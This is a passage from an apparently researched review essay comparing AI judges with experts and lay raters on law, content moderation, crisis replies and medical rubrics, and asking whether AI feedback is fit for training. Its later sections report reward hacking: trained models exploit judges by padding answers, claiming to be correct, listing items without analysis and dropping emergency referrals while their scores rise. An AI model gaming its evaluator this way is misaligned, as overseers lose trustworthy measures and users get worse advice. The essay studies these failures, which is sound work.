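Much legal work is confidential. Bloomberg Law couldn't publish its full results, partly because of obligations to clients, and the 30 tasks in *JudgmentBench* come from a private set of 100. Lawyers are also expensive. Yang and colleagues value the 242 hours lawyers spent on their study at $48,500, and each question in *Legal Research Bench* took about four attorney-hours to build. Researchers therefore tend to use invented cases and very few experts per item.

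A harder problem is that two lawyers can disagree without either being wrong. In one German mock exam, 15 or 16 markers graded each script, and the highest and lowest marks differed by an average of 6.47 points on an 18-point scale. Careless marking explains some of that gap, but German law also forbids examiners from marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong, even if it departs from the model answer.

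In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three Thai bar examiners and a panel of models graded the same 15 answers. Agreement among the examiners (alpha) was 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit but only 0.36 overall. Where the rules were silent, 22 of 26 models matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's, which was also defensible. These models would score well on most measures of agreement but miss a reading that a client's case might depend on.

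Researchers often avoid this problem by leaving out contested questions. Drozdov and colleagues included only questions with answers objective enough for attorneys to agree on, which excluded negotiation, strategy and client counselling. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader with defensible alternative solutions.

### How large is the gap?

AI feedback nearly matches lawyers' judgment when a lawyer has supplied the criteria or a model answer and the law is fairly settled. There is no comparable measurement for tasks where the AI has to identify a missing argument on its own or assess a client's risks.

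Removing the marking criteria lowers both AI-human agreement and agreement among humans, and these studies don't show which falls further. On 16 scripts from a German public-law mock exam, GPT-5 reached a weighted kappa of 0.91 with the instructor when it had the sample solution and the point scheme, the same as human assistants. Without either, it reached only 0.58. Human markers of the same exam also differed more without the point scheme, with a spread of 5.25 points compared with 2.94 for a group that had it.

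## How close is AI feedback to expert judgments of safety?

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to write a defamatory message about a coworker, and the chatbot declines. The request is harmful, the reply breaks no rule, and the refusal is warranted. A company may need any of these three separate judgments. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), at the technology company Cisco, label each conversation separately for harmful intent and harmful content. A security team can then spot repeat abusers even when the model refused them. When the user is in crisis, somebody also has to judge whether the reply was safe for that person, because a reply can break no rule and still fail to mention a crisis line.

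Different safety judgments need different experts. A policy specialist knows how a platform's hate speech rules apply to an unusual case, a clinician can assess a reply to someone with suicidal thoughts, and a scientist can tell whether an answer about toxic chemicals would help a poisoner. Most of the measurements below concern moderation policy and mental health, so they don't show how closely an AI judge would match a chemist.

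### An early trend

Bai and colleagues' paper on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for replacing human harm labels with written principles, includes an early test of whether models could make such judgments. Models were given 438 conversations, each ending in two possible replies, and had to pick the more helpful, honest and harmless one. For the 221 conversations taken from an earlier paper, models could by then pick the better reply well over 90% of the time. The researchers therefore wrote 217 harder ones, mostly subtle tests of harmlessness. In some, the correct choice was a reply that was both harmless and helpful over an evasive one.

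Bai and colleagues compared ordinary language models with preference models (the reward models used in RLHF) trained on several hundred thousand human choices. The larger the language models were, the closer they came to the preference models' performance, and the larger ones improved a lot when they reasoned in writing before choosing. Averaging five such attempts helped a little more. The largest models had 52 billion parameters, and Bai and colleagues took the trend to suggest that even larger ones would be competitive with the preference models.

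That is a long way from matching experts. The preference models were trained on crowdworkers' judgments, and the researchers themselves decided which replies were better. Another test measured whether models could tell harmful from ethical behaviour. For this test, the team kept only conversations that two people had both given the lowest or highest harm score, which removed the borderline cases.

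Models have since become far more capable, and companies now test them more strictly. They compare the models with trained moderators and score both against specialists' labels.

### Trained moderators and specialists

Pinterest has published the most useful comparisons. Its specialists label a reference set of posts, and the company scores its ordinary reviewers and AI judges against those labels. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports results for adult content. With one prompt, GPT-5 caught 13.5 percentage points more of the violations than a single human reviewer, but wrongly flagged 16.5 points more of the acceptable posts. With a prompt designed to avoid false alarms, it flagged about as many acceptable posts as the reviewer but caught 10.3 points fewer of the violations. Changing the prompt therefore changed the share of violations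 caught by about 24 points, more than most differences between models.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on two policy areas that Pinterest doesn't name. Each figure below is the percentage-point difference from one trained reviewer.

| Who labelled | Area A: violations caught | Area A: false alarms | Area B: violations caught | Area B: false alarms |
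|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning) | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three AI verdicts | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

Subtracting false alarms from violations caught gives a rough overall score. On that score, Gemini was 0.7 points ahead of the reviewer in area A and 4.5 ahead in area B, while Claude was 11.3 and 6.3 behind. The best AI judge at least matched one trained reviewer, but a company that picked the wrong model would have done noticeably worse. A majority of three reviewers beat a single reviewer in both areas, while a majority of three AI verdicts scored slightly below the single reviewer.

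Pinterest treats the specialists' labels as the truth and publishes only differences from the reviewer, so we can't tell from its figures how far the judge or the reviewer falls short of a specialist, or how often two specialists would agree. Tian and colleagues do say, however, that the models they tested still fell short of specialist quality.

Other studies measure both how well AI judges agree with people and how well people agree with each other, though with ordinary raters. For the chatbot faults in *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge's kappa with people was 0.71, compared with 0.76 between people. The gap is wider for toxicity in reader comments on news sites. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that language models had a kappa of 0.10 to 0.33 with the reference labels, depending on the model and its settings, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater. One likely reason is that the *EUDAIMONIA*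 judge was looking for a particular fault, while toxicity is closer to an overall impression. People also find such impressions hard to agree on. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators who sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral had a kappa of only 0.50.

### When the rules run to 300 lines

Companies often define a category such as harassment in a sentence or two, so reviewers have to guess at hard cases. Berlin and Swanda write much longer definitions, which they call constitutions. Each one covers a single category, with required elements, exclusions and worked examples, unlike Anthropic's constitution, which is a list of general principles. The one for harassment is more than 300 lines long.

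They gave the same documents to human annotators and to three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1), then counted how often each group of three was not unanimous about the user's intent in 392 conversations from a public safety benchmark.

| Category | Three people not unanimous | Three models not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Non-violent crime | 30.1% | 8.4% |

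The difference is about two conversations for harassment and about 85 for non-violent crime, which covers everything from copyright infringement to drug manufacturing. Berlin and Swanda think people can't hold so many rules in mind and fall back on intuition. They examined the 91 cases where most annotators disagreed with most models, and found that annotators often put a conversation in a neighbouring category, such as financial harm, without also marking it as non-violent crime. Annotators also flagged things that merely sounded harmful, such as a death threat with no identifiable target.

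Three models can agree on a wrong answer, although using models from different companies makes this less likely. Berlin and Swanda also decided for themselves who had read their document correctly. The policy is theirs to interpret, but the result would be more convincing if specialists had labelled the disputed conversations without seeing either side's answer. The result is good evidence that models apply a long rulebook more consistently than annotators do, but weaker evidence that they match the specialists who know why each rule is there.

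A safety verdict can depend more on the definition used than on who applies it. GPT-5.4 labelled the same conversations for non-violent crime using different definitions, including four published by other organisations. Depending on the pair compared, two definitions gave different verdicts on 21% to 59% of the conversations. Two competent judges applying different companies' policies could therefore disagree about half the time.

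### Recognising a good refusal

A judge has to recognise what kind of reply it is reading before it can decide whether a refusal was warranted. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) compares an automated pipeline's labels with one human rater's on 105 replies. The two agreed on 72 (68.6%), with a kappa of 0.56.

The pipeline matched the human on 91% of replies in three categories: 35 of 38 replies that complied, 18 of 21 refusals and 14 of 15 requests for clarification. Most of the disagreements were in two other categories, where the pipeline matched only 5 of 27 replies that the human labelled "safe help" and none of the four replies in the other.

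Safety specialists often want a chatbot to give "safe help." If somebody asks how to get into a locked phone, for example, a good reply might explain how to prove ownership to the manufacturer. A judge that can't tell such a reply from plain compliance or plain refusal isn't ready to assess whether the chatbot struck the right balance. Because only one person rated the replies, there is no figure for agreement between humans, and some of the 22 mismatches may reflect that rater's own idea of the category.

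### Replies to people in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes changes to how ChatGPT replies to people showing signs of psychosis, suicidal thoughts or unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. It reports that more than 170 clinicians contributed, and that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies. These reviewers agreed with each other on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If half the replies were undesirable, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.42 to 0.54.

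The clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. OpenAI's automated tests also showed a large improvement, and the updated model scored 91% to 97% for compliance with the company's guidelines. For signs of psychosis and similar emergencies, the score rose from 27% to 92%.

The two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the automated tests measured progress from an earlier version of GPT-5, not from GPT-4o. OpenAI doesn't report how often its automated grader agreed with a clinician on the same reply, so the agreement gap is unknown. Still, the clinicians' 71% to 77% suggests that a 97% score means something narrower than "97% of clinicians would approve".

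Raters agree more when the question is more concrete. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reanalyses ratings of replies to high-risk messages. The raters' kappa was 0.82 on whether the reply pointed to a specific resource and 0.64 on whether it directly recognised the danger. An AI judge could probably match people easily on the first criterion, because it is close to checking whether the reply contains a phone number.

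*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) compares agreement among clinicians with agreement between clinicians and an AI judge, using a broader set of mental health conversations. Twenty-seven clinicians gave 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's replies were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same reply correlated at 0.41, while a clinician's and the AI judge's correlated at 0.49, so the judge had passed crossover.

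Under the noise model described earlier, a perfect judge would correlate with a clinician at √0.41, or 0.64. The AI judge's correlation of 0.49 is higher than a typical clinician's but well below a perfect judge's, and some of its lead over clinicians may come from making the same mistakes they do.

The same judge did much better on conversations chosen to be clearly high or low in risk. Given one of each, it would identify the riskier one about 98% of the time. Developers often quote figures like this, but the figures leave out the cases in between, where the judgment of a moderator or clinician is most needed.

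The direction of a judge's mistakes also matters. VERA-MH is an open-source test that rates chatbots in simulated conversations about suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), licensed clinicians who applied its rubric were generally consistent with each other. When the AI judge disagreed with them, it most often gave the rating "High Potential for Harm" to a reply the clinicians considered best practice. Overestimating harm is safer than underestimating it when screening for danger, but it penalises some of the best replies.

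### Mistakes and differences of values

Some disagreements about safety are mistakes. For example, an annotator might label a conversation about fraud as financial harm but forget that it is also a non-violent crime. That annotator has misapplied the policy and would probably agree if shown the rule. Better judges and better-trained annotators make fewer of these mistakes.

Other disagreements would remain however careful the raters were. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a crude post touching on Christianity. Under the same policy, one model, gemma4, focused on the insult to Christians and labelled the post intolerant, while another, qwen3.5, focused on the language and labelled it rude. When people chose between the two models' decisions on cases like this, their kappa was only 0.27. Selection explains part of this low agreement, since cases on which two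 models disagree tend to be hard for people too, but it isn't obvious that more skill would reveal the correct label.

The best-known data on this problem come from Google. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue that the usual three to five raters per conversation are too few to tell individual quirks from real differences between groups. They recruited 123 people in the United States, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the same 350 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot. Removing 19 careless raters left 104 ratings of every conversation. A trust and safety expert also labelled each conversation, and a pool of five experts checked the label.

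The crowd's majority disagreed with the experts on 34% of the conversations. In 30%, only the experts considered the conversation unsafe, and in the other 4%, only the crowd did.

Random mistakes can't explain this. If the raters had shared the experts' standard and each had been right more often than not, with only random mistakes, the majority of 104 would almost always have reached the experts' verdict. Either the crowd missed the same problems or it applied a different standard, and both are plausible. In Chi and colleagues' study of emotional support, lay participants often failed to notice that a reply endorsed the user's view of events, even when both trained raters had noticed it. The standards may also have differed, because the Google experts write the raters' guidelines. Their labels therefore partly reflect the company's rules for its chatbot, such as avoiding political controversy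 and brand endorsements. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere belief from rater error needs more work.

Raters' culture also affects the labels. Aroyo and colleagues cite earlier research in which African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments significantly differently from raters in neither group. If a remark offends most members of the group it describes but few people outside it, a single label can't represent both groups' judgments.

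An AI judge that matched Google's experts perfectly would therefore contradict the crowd on a third of these conversations. Better models can't remove that conflict, but a company can choose which judgments to follow and record its choice. Berlin and Swanda found that three in-house documents contradicted each other on questions such as whether criticising a public figure's professional performance is harassment. The team argued about that question and made a ruling. A judge's answer to it can now be right or wrong, but only relative to that ruling.

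### What 98% accuracy can hide

Most replies from a modern chatbot are safe, which makes it easy for a judge to look good. Suppose specialists have labelled 10,000 replies and found 200 of them dangerous. An AI judge gives these verdicts:

| | Judged dangerous | Judged safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actually dangerous | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Actually safe | 100 | 9,700 | 9,800 |

The judge is right on 9,800 of 10,000 replies, or 98%, but it misses half of the dangerous ones. Labeling every reply safe would also be 98% accurate. Kappa, at 0.49, is a better indicator of the problem, but it still gives every miss the same weight. If ten of the 200 dangerous replies could plausibly lead to a death, every number in the table could be the same whether the judge caught all ten or missed them all.

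*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports a similar result. People and a committee of three recent models (Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3) checked whether AI agents had broken the policies they were working under. On 30 runs from one benchmark, two annotators agreed with each other 27 times (kappa 0.52), and the committee agreed with their final verdict 24 times (kappa 0.14). The committee found only one of the five violations the annotators had found, and answering "no violation" every time would have matched the annotators on 25 runs. Five violations are too few for a precise estimate, but they are enough to show that the committee's 80% agreement means little.

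High agreement between humans can be misleading in the same way. The annotators in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* agreed more than 97% of the time on whether a tweet was a scam, yet their average kappa across languages was 0.25, partly because scams were rare. An agreement gap calculated from such percentages would be close to zero for nearly any judge.

Accuracy on the rarest cases is also hard to measure. OpenAI estimated that about 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about five of these, and only some would have received a bad reply. Even if a test included 20 dangerous replies and an AI judge caught ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

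When violations are rare, even a judge that seldom flags acceptable posts can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Dobi and colleagues consider a policy that one post in 1,000 violates. Among a million posts, a judge that catches 90% of violations finds 900. If it also flags 0.1% of the acceptable posts, that adds 999 false alarms, so more than half of its flags are wrong. A human reviewer with the same error rates would have the same problem.

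Researchers can get round this by including a larger share of dangerous cases. Pinterest uses existing risk scores to choose which posts to label, which raised the share of violations in its samples six- to elevenfold. It then reweights the results so that its estimates still describe the whole platform. A safety test can do the same, and report the share of dangerous replies caught by the AI, and the share caught by experts, at each level of severity.

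### Unfamiliar and disguised content

Choosing cases by risk score works best for dangers that the scoring model already detects. Pinterest gives every post some chance of selection so the sample can still include new kinds of violation, but they will be a small part of it at first.

There is little direct evidence on how judges compare with experts when harmful content is new or disguised. Tian and colleagues recheck their judge on the latest specialist-labelled posts and investigate any drop in its performance, but they publish no results from those checks. In a later statement about ChatGPT's handling of self-harm and threats to others, OpenAI said signs of risk can be subtle, spread over several messages or buried in an ordinary conversation, and called detecting them a difficult, long-term challenge. A judge that reads one message at a time would miss some of these signs however good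 its judgment was, which is why Berlin and Swanda's judges read the whole conversation.

Their results offer some reassurance about content that is merely new. They tested their constitutions on real ChatGPT conversations that they hadn't used to refine them. Compared with paragraph-length definitions, the full constitutions reduced disagreement between frontier models by a factor of up to 57. But most of those conversations were harmless and straightforward, and agreement between models can't reveal a danger that all of them miss.

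Experts also miss disguised content, so an AI judge's failures alone wouldn't show that it does worse than they do. In a fair test, specialists and an AI judge would independently review the same new conversations. Researchers would confirm which ones were dangerous by some other means, such as investigating the account or asking the people who wrote them.

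## Does agreement with experts make AI feedback good enough to train on?

A judge's agreement with experts is not enough by itself, because it is measured on ordinary outputs, while training favours whichever outputs the judge scores highest. Suppose 2% of a model's answers have a flaw that makes the judge rank them above every sound answer, and the judge is right about everything else. The judge is then 98% accurate on random samples. But if the model writes 64 answers to a question and training reinforces the top-scoring one, that answer is flawed whenever at least one of the 64 is. The chance of this is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. With 16 answers it is 28%, and with four it is 8%.

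Reinforcement learning repeats this selection at every step and makes the winning kind of answer more common, so the share of flawed answers grows. The judge's scores can't be used to detect this, because they rise whether or not the answers improve. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) corrupted half of the preference labels used to train a reward model. Choosing the model's highest-scoring answer from a batch then worked no better than choosing at random, but the highest score still kept rising as the batches grew.

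Consistent mistakes do the most damage, as with the judge in the first section that overrated reassuring replies. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other biases that training can exploit, such as a preference for answers that are long, flatter the user or claim to be correct. Agreement figures count scattered and consistent mistakes equally, so a judge can reach crossover and still give feedback that is bad to train on. A judge that often disagrees with people can also train a good model, if its mistakes don't reward any particular bad habit.

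### A tie on everyday tasks

Lee and colleagues ran the best-known direct comparison in 2023, using models that are now several generations old. They trained one version of a small Google model, PaLM 2 XS, on human preferences from public datasets, and another on the preferences of a much larger model, PaLM 2 L. Human raters then assessed the results.

| Human raters' verdict | Trained on AI feedback | Trained on human feedback |
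|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Reply harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In head-to-head comparisons, the model trained on AI feedback beat the one trained on human feedback 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on helpful replies. For these tasks, AI feedback was about as good to train on as feedback from ordinary annotators.

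The judge's agreement with people predicted these results poorly. It matched human choices on harmlessness at most 72% of the time, yet the model trained on its choices was safer than the one trained on human choices. On summaries it reached 78%, compared with 73 to 77% between people, but Lee and colleagues had kept only pairs on which the annotators were confident, which made the judge's task easier. When they used PaLM 2 XS itself as the judge, agreement on summaries was only 63%, but raters still preferred the resulting model to the starting one 68% of the time, not significantly below the 71% with the first judge. Agreement did matter in a separate test of two models, where the one trained on more accurate labels did better.

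None of this involved expert work, and Lee and colleagues write that carefully trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine and law.

### Gains that come from a weak start

A model can improve after AI feedback even if the feedback contributed little. In many open projects, GPT-3.5 wrote the sample answers that a model imitates before the feedback stage, and the more capable GPT-4 then supplied the feedback. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Sharma, Keh and colleagues asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the sample answers too.

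When models were first trained on answers written by GPT-3.5, feedback from GPT-4 or Claude could raise their win rate by more than ten percentage points. But models trained only to imitate GPT-4's answers, with no feedback, did as well or better. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and gave the feedback, the feedback added little. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from using a weak teacher in the first stage. Llama 7B, the weakest performer, gained the least from GPT-4's feedback, so a weak underlying model doesn't explain the gain.

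Only AI judges scored these models, and the model that gave the feedback also did the scoring. That should have helped the models trained on its feedback, which makes their failure to score higher more convincing. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying the result to human feedback, because people find it much easier to compare good answers than to write them. The result also has limited relevance to the leading AI companies, which have no better model to imitate. It does establish that a fair test must hold the starting model, the sample answers and the questions fixed, and change only who gives the feedback.

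### Physicians' rubrics against models' rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues came close to such a test in medicine. They trained versions of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, each with a different reward, on about 3,500 questions from HealthBench, which has physician-written criteria. They then tested each version on 1,000 other questions.

| Source of the training reward | Score on physicians' criteria |
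|---|---|
| A judge's overall rating, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by a model that saw a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |

The 1.1-point difference between the last two rows is probably noise, so the model-written rubrics were about as good for training as the physicians'. That is impressive, because the test used physicians' criteria and should have favoured the model trained on them. But the reference answer added almost four points, and it took the place of an expert. The same cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, both gave the training rewards and marked the test.

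Later work suggests that physicians' edits still improve model-written rubrics. In *ClinAlign* (2026), models trained on rubrics that physicians had edited beat models trained on the unedited drafts, with some of the largest gains on HealthBench. Better drafting may narrow that difference. *Rubricon* (2026) refines model-written rubrics over two rounds, and a model trained on the refined rubrics scored higher on physicians' criteria throughout training than one trained on rubrics from a rival method. *Rubricon* did not include a model trained on physicians' rubrics, though, so the result shows that model-written rubrics are improving but not that they match physicians' rubrics.

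It is not yet clear whether agreement with experts makes AI feedback good enough to train on in law. Yang and colleagues point out that much of this research assumes a rubric derived from a reference answer is about as informative as one written by an expert. But in professions that depend on judgment, the reference answers themselves are disputed.

Models' rubrics still differ a good deal from people's. *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that rubrics written without examples shared little wording with human ones and overlapped only moderately in meaning. Giving the model rubrics for related questions as examples helped. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the differences matter. Its judges had to choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, covering chat, coding, science and safety, and only the source of the rubric changed.

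| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | A human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Using more computing to generate up to 32 rubrics per question didn't help Gemini 3 Flash, which stayed at about 57%. Two criteria picked at random from a human rubric raised it to 75%. The five rubric-writing methods that Zhang and colleagues analysed recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method wrote matched no human criterion.

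One request in the benchmark is for Java code that converts database queries from SQL to MongoDB "to handle all the cases". This isn't feasible, and the human rubric requires the answer to say so. The model's rubric required particular software libraries instead, so the judge accepted an answer that falsely claimed to cover every case and rejected the honest one.

The real difference is probably smaller than the 22 to 28 points in the table. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as those where the worse answer was longer or sounded more confident. This lowers the scores of unaided judges, as GPT-4o mini's below-chance results suggest. On the safety pairs, Gemini 3 Flash got 25 to 29% right with its own rubrics and about 90% with human ones, but there were only about 80 such pairs. Newer models may also write better rubrics than these did.

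Experts seem to be moving from applying standards to writing them. For *Xpertbench* (2026), experts wrote 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task and supplied sample assessments to calibrate the judge. An interviewee in the training-data business told Barber and Denain that domain knowledge and skilled prompting matter more than machine learning skills for creating tasks. Some projects already go further and use experts mainly as editors. ClinAlign extracted general principles from physicians' edits and used them to generate rubrics for another 16,872 medical questions. *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), which presents a medical model, had a senior medical student spot-check 130 model-written rubrics, which is very little checking for medical training data.

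### How training exploits a rubric

Models can hack the reward even with a good rubric, because the judge may misapply a criterion or the criteria may leave out something that matters. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these problems by training models on medical and science questions and having three frontier models recheck the training judge's verdicts.

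Before training, GPT-4o mini, the weaker of the two judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used, agreed with the three frontier models on 83% of medical verdicts. Training then increasingly favored answers that the judge accepted and the frontier models did not. At each checkpoint, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to mark as met. All three frontier models rejected 39% of these verdicts early in training and 65% by the end. The judge often accepted answers that contained only one of two required elements. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the judge's scores continued to rise.

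A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had agreed with the three frontier models 92% of the time. With this judge, the share of wrong credits in medicine stayed between 15% and 21% throughout training. Better judging prevented most of this kind of hacking, but it didn't fix the rubrics. The three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. Training had made the answers more complete but also less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

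Mahmoud and colleagues had found that the three models applied criteria about as consistently as human graders. Matching human graders evidently didn't protect against rubrics that left things out. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, which are easier to list than the many ways an answer can go wrong. Experts didn't compare the answers in this study, so the judgment that the answers got worse also comes from AI.

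Adding up points also lets a reply earn most of the marks while omitting an essential step. Under the rubric for the breathless patient in the first section, a reply that does everything except send her to the emergency department still scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this loophole can affect training. A small model trained on medical rubrics improved from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's case-specific criteria. On separate physician-written criteria, such as whether the reply clearly states an emergency referral, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

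The incentive was visible before training began. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9. The researchers then grouped the criteria, gave credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, and withheld that credit for faults such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physician criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's. But the damage depends on the field. In writing and everyday dialogue, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model.

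Verifiers have loopholes too, as when the coding model looked up the fix in a project's later history. But Barber and Denain reported in early 2026 that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year.

### When judge and trainee share blind spots

AI judges tend to favour answers that resemble their own, a bias known as self-preference. A judge and a trainee from the same company may also have learned the same false facts, in which case the judge will miss the errors those facts cause.

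To measure how far a related judge can be misled, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* graded the answers with a judge from the same family as the training judge and with an unrelated one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Before training, the related judge passed answers that DeepSeek failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half. Both judges rated the answers worse after training, but the related judge recorded a smaller decline. This measures shared errors in general, and self-preference may account for only part of them.

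A model can improve when it judges its own training. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, human raters preferred the replies of a model trained this way to those of the starting model 66% of the time. The greater risk is using the same judge for training and the final test. Rubricon used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite for both, so its scores, like those of Gunjal and colleagues, should be discounted somewhat.

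### How many expert labels can a judge save?

If developers can't trust a judge's scores after training, they need experts to check the model, even if a judge does some of the work. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that a judge no more accurate than the model it evaluates can cut the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

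The method they analyse works like this. A judge marks a very large number of answers as right or wrong, and experts mark a small random sample of them. The difference between experts and judge on that sample gives an estimate of the judge's bias, which the developer then subtracts from the judge's average. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' verdicts, each expert label becomes worth at most

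1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used alone. Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge agrees with the experts no more often than the model answers correctly, which gives the factor of two.

For example, suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a judge agrees with the experts on 900 verdicts. If the judge catches all 100 wrong answers but also rejects 100 right ones, ρ² is 0.44 and each expert label is worth 1.8 labels used without the judge. A developer could then use about 560 expert labels instead of 1,000. A judge that approves everything also agrees with the experts 90% of the time but saves no expert labels.

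The proof assumes that answers are scored as right or wrong, experts supply the true answer, the sample is random and the estimate is correct on average. In tests on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the saving was often well below half, and it exceeded half only when a top model judged a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts helped slightly.

The limit is less strict when judging is easier than answering. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model it evaluates could, at best, reduce the number of expert labels needed to a quarter. Checking a reply against a physician's rubric is often easier than writing the reply, so the less strict limit may well apply to rubric-based judges, although experts then have to spend time writing the rubric. The theorem is also about measuring a model rather than training one. A developer might train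 a model successfully on AI feedback alone and still need hundreds of expert labels to find out whether the training had worked.

### Repairing the judge

Panels of judges help if their members make different mistakes. In the opening example, suppose a second judge must also approve each answer. If it catches 90% of the flawed answers that the first judge approves, both judges wrongly approve only 0.2% of answers, and the chance of selecting a flawed one from 64 falls from 73% to 12%. If it catches only half, because the two models tend to miss the same flaws, the chance is 47%. Replacing one judge with a model from another company would help more than adding a third from the same family.

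Audits by experts work best on the answers that training favours. In the same example, a random sample of 20 answers has a 67% chance of containing no flawed ones, whereas about 15 of 20 winning answers would be flawed. Timing also matters. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) had a trained practitioner compare 80 pairs of coaching replies from four stages of training. The practitioner agreed with the judge less as the coach improved, probably because the replies no longer contained obvious mistakes. Two practitioners might also have agreed with each other less, so this doesn't prove that the judge was less accurate on later replies, but an audit from the first week of training clearly can't show that the judge is reliable in the last. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a suitable design, in which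 experts rank attempts from four periods of training alongside attempts by Claude and Codex, without knowing which is which.

Between audits, a stronger AI judge can help detect when a model starts exploiting the judge it is trained on. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) graded a model's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one from another family. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model has probably begun to exploit the training judge. Constant generosity can't explain this divergence, because it shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount. To counter the exploitation, the paper leaves out random criteria at each step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list.

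Other judges gather evidence before they decide. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) contrasts these judges, which carry out explicit checks, with ordinary ones, which use only the material they are given. Even a simple check can expose undeserved scores. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), models had learned to raise their scores by asserting that their answers were correct. Their scores fell when the judge had to quote supporting text for each criterion about content. But a quotation proves only that the answer contains the words, so detecting a false medical claim would still require a source, a calculation or an expert.

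Retraining the judge on its known errors closes the loopholes that people have found. Developers can also repair the rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports that models trained on its improved rubrics did better on general chat tests without simply writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. But a retrained judge has new weaknesses, and the model it trains keeps changing. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) treats the ability to assess answers from later models as a separate property that a judge needs. Each round of retraining therefore requires new expert labels on the model's latest answers, which are harder to judge than earlier ones.

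## Which domains will close first, and what predicts the order?

Tasks within one profession differ too much for a ranking of whole professions to be useful. In the review of healthcare judges by Li and colleagues, GPT-4's scores correlated with experts' at 0.92 on an exam-style test of information gathering, while the newer GPT-4o managed only 0.48 on the safety of counselling replies. Five features of a task might predict how soon an AI judge catches up with experts at it:

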